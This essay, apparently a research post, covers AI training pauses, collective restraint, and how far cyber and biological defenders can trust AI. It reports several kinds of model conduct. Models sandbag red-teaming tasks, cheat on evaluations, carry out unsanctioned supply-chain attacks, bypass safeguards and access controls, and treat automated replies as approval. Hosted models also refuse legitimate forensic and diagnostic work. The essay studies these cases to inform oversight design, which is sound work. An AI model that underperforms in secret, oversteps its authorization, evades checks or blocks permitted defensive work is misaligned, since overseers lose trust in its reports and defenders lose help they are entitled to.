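On November 30, Anthropic announced the longest delay, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, moved staff to safety and monitoring, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model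 that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Outsiders could not easily tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic down. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might have recently finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another thought that a whistleblower would come forward if Anthropic had falsely claimed so publicly to have paused. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic should be well placed to settle the question.

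### Why one company cannot slow down for long

These pauses show that a company can stop by itself for days or weeks, but the argument depends on much longer ones. Amodei's extra year or two is between 9 and 17 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. He calls even six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

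OpenAI makes the same complaint. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's conclusion that shared standards are essential to keep more cautious developers from falling behind.

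A single company's restraint is limited mostly by how much ground it is willing to lose. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Neither thinks things have reached that point. RogerDearnaley explains why a company that takes the danger seriously might still press on. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. But if a joint slowdown raised the chance to 90%, Anthropic should prefer it to racing. OpenAI can reason the same way about itself, which puts the two companies in a stag hunt, where each prefers slowing down together but would rather race than stop alone.

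In September Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The pauses so far don't amount to an industry-wide slowdown, because they came at different times and stopped different kinds of work. His November proposal is closer to collective restraint. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading chains of thought.

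Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total error of 700, one that divides the page into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 and one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.56. The second then appears to be far past a limit of 0.68 that the first has yet to reach. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this distortion. It would be harder to get competitors to accept a limit that some of them will reach sooner than others.

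The case for collective restraint is therefore strong if alignment needs an extra year or more. If a few weeks of repairs before each new model are enough, companies can make them alone, as they did in 2026.

### Objections to slowing down

One objection to a slowdown is that it would delay the next models, and safety researchers need advanced models to study. Pachocki says concrete progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI. Reading chains of thought, for example, became possible only when models learned to reason in writing. A commenter on Soares's post gives a similar example from image recognition, where researchers can mostly make sense of the features inside large networks but not those inside very small ones. But researchers would still have existing models to study during a slowdown, and Amodei calls these an almost endless gold mine of insight. The objection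 is stronger against a long halt, during which researchers might eventually run out of things to learn from old models, than against a one-year delay.

Others doubt that developers would use the time well. Evidence from the pauses is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic found and fixed real weaknesses, but the concrete results they announced were mostly security fixes, which contain a misbehaving model but do not make it behave better. A company could also spend a pause strengthening its next model. Lifland and colleagues would therefore require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results, so that competitors would also benefit from any capability gains.

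A more technical worry is that computing power could build up unused during a pause. Suppose a developer normally doubles the size of its largest training run every six months, but pauses for two years while still buying chips at the same rate. Its next run could be 16 times larger than its last, and researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. Lifland and colleagues compare such idle capacity to "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Companies can use the chips to serve paying customers instead, but they can switch them back to training, and in the meantime they can generate training data and improve their methods. Raising the permitted size of runs in steps would help as long as the agreement holds. In case it breaks down, Lifland and colleagues have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would deny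 both sides the chips they had built up.

A pause by careful developers may also help careless ones, including those in authoritarian states, which is one reason Amodei considers a complete stop undesirable. Lifland and colleagues reply that the United States can slow down and then speed up again if China is about to overtake it. China would also slow somewhat, because its progress draws on American models. This works less well among American companies, which have smaller leads over one another and cannot order one another to wait. A law that binds all of them would answer the objection within the United States.

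Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to build much smarter models quickly is defense. He thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, and that there is now only a short time to use the best available models to protect critical systems. He doesn't accept this as an excuse for racing ahead regardless of the consequences. How long the world can safely slow down will depend partly on how much capability defenders need and how far they can trust it.

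## Cyber defense and the trust it places in AI

A defender can use an AI system without trusting it if somebody can check its work. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a stranger to look for ways to break into the shop, and the stranger reports that a screwdriver opens the back window from outside. The shopkeeper can test this without trusting the stranger, but would need to trust him before handing over the keys and leaving him to guard the shop at night.

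Cyber defenders can use AI to produce checkable output, which is work that people can verify without trusting the system that produced it. They can also give a system standing authority, which is permission to act on live computers without anyone reviewing each action first. Only standing authority clearly requires an aligned system, because the system's actions take effect before anyone checks them. If checkable output fails its check, the defender discards it and loses only time.

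| Task | What a faulty or disloyal system could do | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Report flaws that don't exist, or withhold real ones | Reproducing each flaw, planting known flaws |
| Writing patches | Fix only what the tests cover, or add a new weakness | Tests the system has not seen, human review |
| Proving code correct | Prove less than people think it has proved | A proof checker, people who read the claim |
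| Triaging alerts | Dismiss the signs of a real attack | Staged attacks, rereading dismissed alerts |
| Responding to an intrusion | Cut off the wrong computers, or leave the attacker a way back | Mostly checks after the event |

### Finding flaws

A report of a flaw is the easiest of these outputs to check, because one working example proves the flaw exists. If a system reports that a file crashes a program, an engineer can test this by opening the file on a spare computer.

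In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted and tried to repair them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model attacked current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with a verifiable goal and no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than earlier models on the easy, medium and hard tasks but solved none of the elite ones. OpenAI says the model also found a way to take over a computer through its web browser, and several flaws in a hardened operating system. These tests measured attack, but defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before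 attackers do.

An AI system's omissions are harder to check than its reports. A disloyal system could report nine flaws and withhold a tenth, leaving no report of the tenth to test. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) writes that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

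Defenders can plant flaws and see whether the system reports them. If it withholds one flaw in ten, the chance that it reports all 20 planted flaws is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the test would usually reveal a gap. But an honest system also misses some flaws, and a clever one might tell planted flaws from real ones. Running systems from several developers on the same code helps, since one may report what another withheld. Even without these checks, defenders still learn of nine flaws for every one withheld, but a short list could lead people to stop looking for more.

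### Patches and proofs

A flaw report is correct if one input causes trouble, but a patch is correct only if no input still does, and tests can try only some inputs. Suppose a program crashes on file names longer than 255 characters, and the test uses a name with 300. A patch that rejects only names of exactly 300 characters would pass. Few programmers would write that, but an AI system trained to pass tests might. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

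Whoever checks a patch therefore needs tests that the system has never seen and cannot edit. A second AI system can also attack the patched program, and a single successful attack shows that the patch has failed. A disloyal system might still hide a new weakness that no test covers, which could do more damage than the original flaw if thousands of companies install the patch. So people should read important patches before release, and many are short enough to read.

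A formal proof can cover every input a program might receive. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program always meets it. Another program, the proof checker, then checks each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or even read the proof, as with the reported machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

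The specification may require less than people think. For example, a specification for a program that sorts a list of names might require only that the result be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets it, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification also has to require that the result contain the same names as the original. A disloyal system that wrote both the program and the specification could leave a gap like this on purpose, so people need to write the specification themselves or read it very closely.

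A proof about software also depends on the hardware working as its makers describe. The Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, let programs on many Intel processors read memory that the operating system had blocked them from accessing. Even a flawless proof about the operating system would not have prevented this. Software around the proven part can also fail. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems and traced them to wrong assumptions behind the proofs.

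The proof checker could have a bug too. A good checker has a core small enough for experts to inspect, and they can also run several independently written checkers on the same proof. These precautions matter more when AI writes the proof. A capable system that cannot find a valid proof may look for a bug in the checker, much as OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them.

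Proofs are most useful for small, critical components whose purpose people can state exactly, such as code that encrypts messages. Stating exactly what it means for a hospital's whole network to be secure would be much harder.

### Unrequested actions during checkable work

Checking a system's output doesn't protect anyone from what the system does while producing it. The July break-in at Hugging Face came out of work that was easy to check, since each agent only had to submit a piece of data proving it had succeeded. In a similar incident, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

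Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI also tested whether the model would behave this way. In the test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model to complete a hacking evaluation and used other AI models to simulate its surroundings, so nothing the model did touched a real computer. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity.

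AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, against targets outside the evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed such an attack after AISI explicitly told it that it could target only named local systems.

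These percentages don't predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use, with its filters on. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in OpenAI's evaluation, and OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. A model may well behave better in an office and worse in a hacking exercise, which is more like searching for flaws.

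Defenders can respond by containing the AI system. A system that looks for flaws in code needs a copy of the code but usually no internet connection. Building a container is ordinary security engineering, but containers failed at several leading organizations in 2026. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is reviewing its evaluations so that containment holds even if a model tests its limits. Until containers are more reliable, defenders need a system that mostly stays within bounds on its own, even for work they can check.

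### Alerts and automatic response

Security software at a large company can produce thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless. Triage means deciding which ones a person should review. A triage system changes nothing on the network, but people rarely review the alerts it dismisses, so in practice they trust it a good deal.

Rereading a sample of the dismissed alerts gives limited protection. Suppose the system dismisses 10,000 alerts in a day, 50 of which come from a real intrusion, and staff reread 100 at random. They have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 50, and they may not recognize it. Staged attacks are a better check, because staff know which alerts the system should raise. Staff should also keep the raw logs where the system can't alter them.

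AI triage partly worked at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a language model that sorts security signals with helping to reveal the break-in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reported in a second account that the alerts' priority stayed too low, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Disloyalty by the model did not cause this failure. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

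Responding to attacks automatically requires the most trust. To stop an intruder, a system has to be able to disconnect computers, cancel passwords or block traffic. A faulty system could take a hospital's records offline because of a false alarm. One working against its operators could leave the intruder a way back in, or lock out the people who might stop it. Logs would reveal much of this only after it happened.

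OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how often a current model oversteps. In a simulation summarized in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In some of the flagged cases, GPT-6 Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard or bypassed access controls to create users directly in a database. Its rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks may be tolerable for an office assistant whose work people review. But if the rate carried over to a security system that handled 1,600 tasks a day, that system would overstep about once a day, and it would have the power to do more damage. OpenAI warns, in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

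Requiring approval for each action helps only if a person answers the requests. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked permission to carry out an attack and received an automatic reply that left the decision to its judgment. The model sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after reasoning that it probably came from a machine.

Defenders can also limit what an AI system is allowed to do. They might let it disconnect an employee's laptop for an hour, which does little harm if the system is wrong, but not let it touch administrator accounts or backups. Each restriction lowers the level of alignment the job requires. Attackers could still abuse a narrow permission by faking signs of an intrusion so that the system disconnects healthy computers.

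### The forensic work at Hugging Face

A perfectly loyal system is no use to a defender if it refuses the work. After the break-in, Hugging Face had to give an AI model large volumes of real attack commands to find out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff started with leading commercial models hosted by their providers. According to Hugging Face's first account, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

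The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own infrastructure. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. No attack data and none of the credentials left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work with its own open-source models when the two companies connected.

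Hugging Face needed only limited trust in GLM-5.2 because staff could compare an entry in the timeline with the log it came from. They would have had more trouble noticing an omission, such as a stolen password missing from the model's list. The company also began replacing secrets more broadly as a precaution, which would limit the harm from a missing entry.

Defenders need AI models to be willing to help, which is a separate requirement from loyalty. In this case, Anthropic's filters were meant to keep its models from helping attackers, but Hugging Face wanted help with material that looked like an attack. Better motives would not have helped the models identify who was asking. Developers could address this by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them.

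Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Nvidia responded more broadly by launching an alliance to give defenders open tools, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Amodei agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but disputed that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more in some cases where they have a strong advantage.

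A model that will help any defender will also help an attacker. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site offered more than 6,500 models whose safety filters had been removed. Refusals by hosted models can therefore hurt honest defenders more than attackers who can already get such models. Safety filters still keep many attackers from using the strongest models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so a defender who relies on it is roughly half a year behind an attacker with the newest closed model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for reading logs after the July attack, but it might not be good enough to stop a stronger attacker in real time.

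### When attacks outpace human review

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of Hugging Face's 17,000 events would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, which is far more time than reviewers have during an attack. In the Zero Energy test, the median time to break in was 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget reports.

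The test does not show that defenders would lose such a race. The simulated network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. An error in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days and to make sure they can isolate compromised systems.

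Human review can fall behind an attack. Suppose an intruder reaches a new computer every 5 minutes, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each proposal to disconnect one. After an hour, the intruder has reached 12 computers and the defender has disconnected three. Four reviewers could keep pace, but an intruder ten times faster would require 40.

Some checks on an AI's work speed up along with the AI. Computers can rerun an attack, test a patch or check a proof without waiting for a person, and defenders can do most of this before an attack starts. Fixing flaws early leaves less to do in an emergency, although organizations often take a long time to install patches. A decision to disconnect a computer is harder to check by machine, because the right choice depends on what the intruder is doing, which nobody fully knows yet. A second AI system could review the decision, but the defender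 would then have to trust that system too, and it may make the same mistake if both run on the same model.

A simple rule can respond quickly to the most obvious attacks without an aligned AI system. A company might program its network to disconnect any computer that suddenly starts encrypting thousands of files, as ransomware does. An ordinary program with no motives of its own can do this. But an attacker who guesses the rule can encrypt the files slowly enough to stay under the limit. Catching that attacker in time may require judgments faster than people can make them, which would mean giving an AI system authority over live computers.

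## Biological defense and the trust it places in AI

Biological defenders usually have more time to make a decision than cyber defenders, because an outbreak spreads over days or weeks while an intruder can cross a network in minutes. Biological defenders therefore rarely need to give an AI system standing authority to act. Some layers of biological defense don't need advanced AI.

| Layer | What advanced AI could add | What people have to trust |
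|---|---|---|
| Masks and protective clothing | Little | The manufacturer, the fit |
| Cleaner air and germicidal light | Little | Measurements of the air and light |
| Wastewater and clinical surveillance | Judgments about unfamiliar germs | Ordinary software, follow-up tests |
| Screening of DNA orders | Recognition of dangerous designs that resemble nothing known | The list of dangerous sequences, whoever runs the software |
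| New tests, drugs and vaccines | Faster design | Laboratory tests and clinical trials |

### Masks, clean air and surveillance

A respirator mask catches particles because of their size and motion, so the wearer doesn't need to know which germ they carry. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch. If it fits, it works as well against an engineered airborne virus as against a natural one. Ventilation and air filters also work on any airborne germ. Germicidal lamps damage a microbe's genetic material with ultraviolet light. Ordinary germicidal light harms eyes and skin, so building managers usually aim it at the air near the ceiling. Far-UVC lamps, which use a shorter wavelength, may be safe around people, although researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure.

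Several modest protections can combine into a strong one. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. If masks prevent 40% of those infections and cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest, the number falls to 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. The percentages are invented, and real ones would depend on how many people wear masks and how many buildings have good filters.

Laboratories can already test sewage for the genetic material of a known virus. To find an unknown one, they can sequence all the genetic material in the sample and look for sequences that are becoming more common. If an unfamiliar sequence turns up twice in one week's sample, then 4, 8 and 16 times in the following weeks, a simple program can raise an alarm without identifying the sequence.

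AI could help judge whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* links to a Wired article about the startup Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. A false alarm from such a model would waste some follow-up tests. Dismissing a real threat would do more harm, but health officials can keep the simple growth alarm running alongside the model.

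### Testing what AI designs

Researchers can check a vaccine designed by an AI system. They test it first on cells and animals, then on a small group of volunteers. In the largest trials, they randomly give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare the results. None of these steps depends on who designed the vaccine or why. A diagnostic test is even easier to check, because a laboratory can run it on samples it knows are infected or clean.

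Testing can also correct a designer's mistakes as the work goes on. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 recipes for producing a protein, so a bad suggestion from the model led to only one failed test. The cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

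Laboratory testing is a weaker check on an AI-designed product if the system that designed it also interprets the results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 laboratory tasks, reports that everyday experiments produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The system could misread these results or, if disloyal, exploit their ambiguity. A second laboratory would catch many such errors by repeating the important experiments without relying on the same AI system.

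Emergencies weaken the check further, because governments want to shorten trials. A shorter trial misses harms that appear only after it ends, and a smaller one is more likely to miss a rare harm. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 15,000 people has a 22% chance of seeing no such injuries, and one that gives it to 3,000 has a 74% chance. Even large trials miss very rare harms. In April 2021, US regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine over six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million doses.

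A disloyal AI designer could deliberately cause harms that a short trial would miss, which an ordinary mistake would do only by chance. Regulators can limit what the AI chooses. If a vaccine uses a delivery method that millions of people have already received, and the AI picks only which piece of the virus to include, most of the earlier safety evidence still applies. Governments can also vaccinate in stages and buy vaccines from several design teams so that one bad design doesn't reach everyone.

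### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and check who the customer is. Neither check needs advanced AI. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the sequence comparison is meant to rule out danger but in practice rules out only known sequences of concern and their close variants.

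AI has nevertheless made the comparison less reliable. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins had passed the software that companies use for screening. The researchers worked on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. They helped screening companies develop an update, which the companies shipped before the findings appeared in *Science*. The updated software flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

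The repair has held up fairly well so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four updated tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two caught them reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The researchers warn that the tools would fail if AI could design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones, which current design models seem largely unable to do. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a detection program, the first complete AI-designed virus genomes, which infect only bacteria, still resemble natural ones closely enough for existing screening to detect.

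If that resemblance disappeared, screening software would need advanced AI to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it looks like. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that closing the gap will probably require AI-powered tools, but Wittmann's group says that no such tool is ready for use.

A company that uses AI to screen orders would have to decide how much authority to give it. If the company kept its existing comparison software and let the AI only add warnings, it would need little trust in the model. A faulty or disloyal model could waste reviewers' time or fail to flag a dangerous order, but every order flagged by the existing software would still reach a person.

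But companies also want fewer false alarms. The review of red-teaming describes an evaluation of BLAST, the leading program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a pathogen or toxin. An AI system that dismissed false alarms would save a lot of work, but it could also dismiss a real alarm, and nobody would look at the order again. Companies can test such a system with planted orders, but these have the same weakness as planted software flaws.

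### Sharing screening tools between companies and countries

Companies that share screening tools have to trust one another even if no advanced AI is involved. A DNA maker that sends its orders to an outside screening firm trusts the firm with its customers' secrets. The firm's list of dangerous sequences has to be fairly complete, but such a list could help an attacker. Wittmann's group, for example, keeps its sensitive data private and requires researchers to request access through an organization in Geneva. A company may therefore have to rely on a list that it cannot fully examine.

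Rival countries would find this harder to accept. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so a buyer American companies refuse might order there instead. Under a US policy of November 2026, however, approved screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A Chinese company that used an American screener might therefore give the US government information about Chinese laboratories.

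The two countries could avoid this by agreeing on a standard and each running its own software. Each could then place harmless test orders with the other's companies to see whether they react. ChinaTalk considers screening a good subject for talks between the two governments because it is narrow and fairly easy to verify, and it would place little burden on AI developers. Even without an agreement, the United States has some leverage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) notes that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

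Publishing inspection results could help attackers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers by 2030. Another goal is to keep attackers from finding out which providers might let an order through. If 80% screened, an attacker who chose a provider at random would have an 80% chance of being screened. A public list of companies that failed inspection would help the attacker avoid screening. Governments may therefore have to share inspection results with each other but not with the public, which means that outsiders could not check them.

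### Models that could help an attacker

A model with enough knowledge of viruses to design a vaccine may also help somebody make a weapon. As with hacking, a perfectly obedient model would help a malicious user unless its developer had trained it to refuse or blocked the request. Releasing such a model safely therefore depends on safeguards that hold up against people who try to get around them.

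Developers commonly set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, distinguished models that could help a novice create a known biological threat from those that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models' scores on biology tests have already led to higher levels of protection. Anthropic gave a similar reason in a September 2026 notice to users whose biology questions Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged. The notice described the model as "more capable" and its safeguards as stronger "as a result".

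The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want protection outside their own models. In a June letter presented in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they and many others asked for a law requiring screening of DNA orders.

It is hard to say when a model has crossed a threshold, because answering questions about biology is different from doing biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

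The study's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. From late June to August 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that modeled steps in producing a virus. The virus they used is a common tool in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet.

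Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate handicap, to 2.62, a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

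So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome.

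The trial is also old for this field. Hong's team published it in February 2026, but even the newest models, which arrived when the trial was well under way, are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Bad advice may therefore have been part of what held the novices back in 2025, and better models would not give it. The trial gives some reassurance about the models of mid-2025 and much less about those of late 2026.

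The effect appears larger for biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Safeguards can also stop people trying to detect diseases. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about clinical metagenomics, which identifies germs by sequencing the genetic material in a patient's sample. Four leading open-weight models answered it, and a molecular biologist gave the best two answers 85%. This was one question with one judge, but the refusal resembles Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models after the July break-in.

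Vetted access could help defenders without opening a model to everyone. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its strongest models. Vetted access doesn't work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot choose who uses them after release.

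### Defenses that can proceed now

Governments can stock masks, clean indoor air, monitor wastewater and prepare hospitals without waiting for progress in alignment. They can also build laboratories and trial networks, which they will need to check AI-designed vaccines no matter how trustworthy AI becomes. The main obstacles are a lack of money and political attention.

The same is true of ordinary DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the November policy, which will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the lab. It takes full effect in October 2027, and the National Institute of Standards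 and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems.

Privately funded buyers are exempt. Only Congress can close that gap, and NTI urges it to do so. NIST's duties also depend on funding it may not get. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), that the policy doesn't require owners to replace benchtop machines already in use. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because screening is only one of many tools.

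Vetted researchers can use today's AI to design vaccines and drugs as long as independent laboratories and full trials check the results. Companies that screen DNA orders can add AI warnings to their existing software once the tools are good enough. Public release of the strongest biological models has to wait for reliable safeguards. Alignment becomes strictly necessary only if people want to skip a check and rely on the model instead, for instance by letting it clear suspicious DNA orders alone or by approving a vaccine without a proper trial.

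## Societal resilience and the reliability that alignment must reach

Some people who want stronger defenses argue that if society can contain the damage when AI systems fail, those systems could fail more often without raising the total risk. How far this holds depends on the kind of failure.

### Who makes the claim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the strongest case for relying on society's defenses. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology that people will adopt gradually and keep under control. They think the main defenses against both misuse and misalignment lie outside the model, for example in email filters, secure operating systems and financial controls. They use "resilience" broadly, to include reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm after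 a shock.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea more exactly as adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of spread. One example is a company defending itself against criminals who use AI to write convincing emails that trick its staff. The company can make staff names harder to find, train staff to spot such emails, and plant misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on AI models, which they expect to work less well as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

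Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to speed up defensive technology in particular. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people, or good AI systems, are in charge. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid but fades within two months because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people follow the devices' instructions to wear masks or stay home.

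These writers mean somewhat different things by "resilience", and the word is vague. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that more than 50 experts could not agree on a definition, although the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". Writing the claim as a formula makes it easier to test.

### How much containment relaxes the requirement

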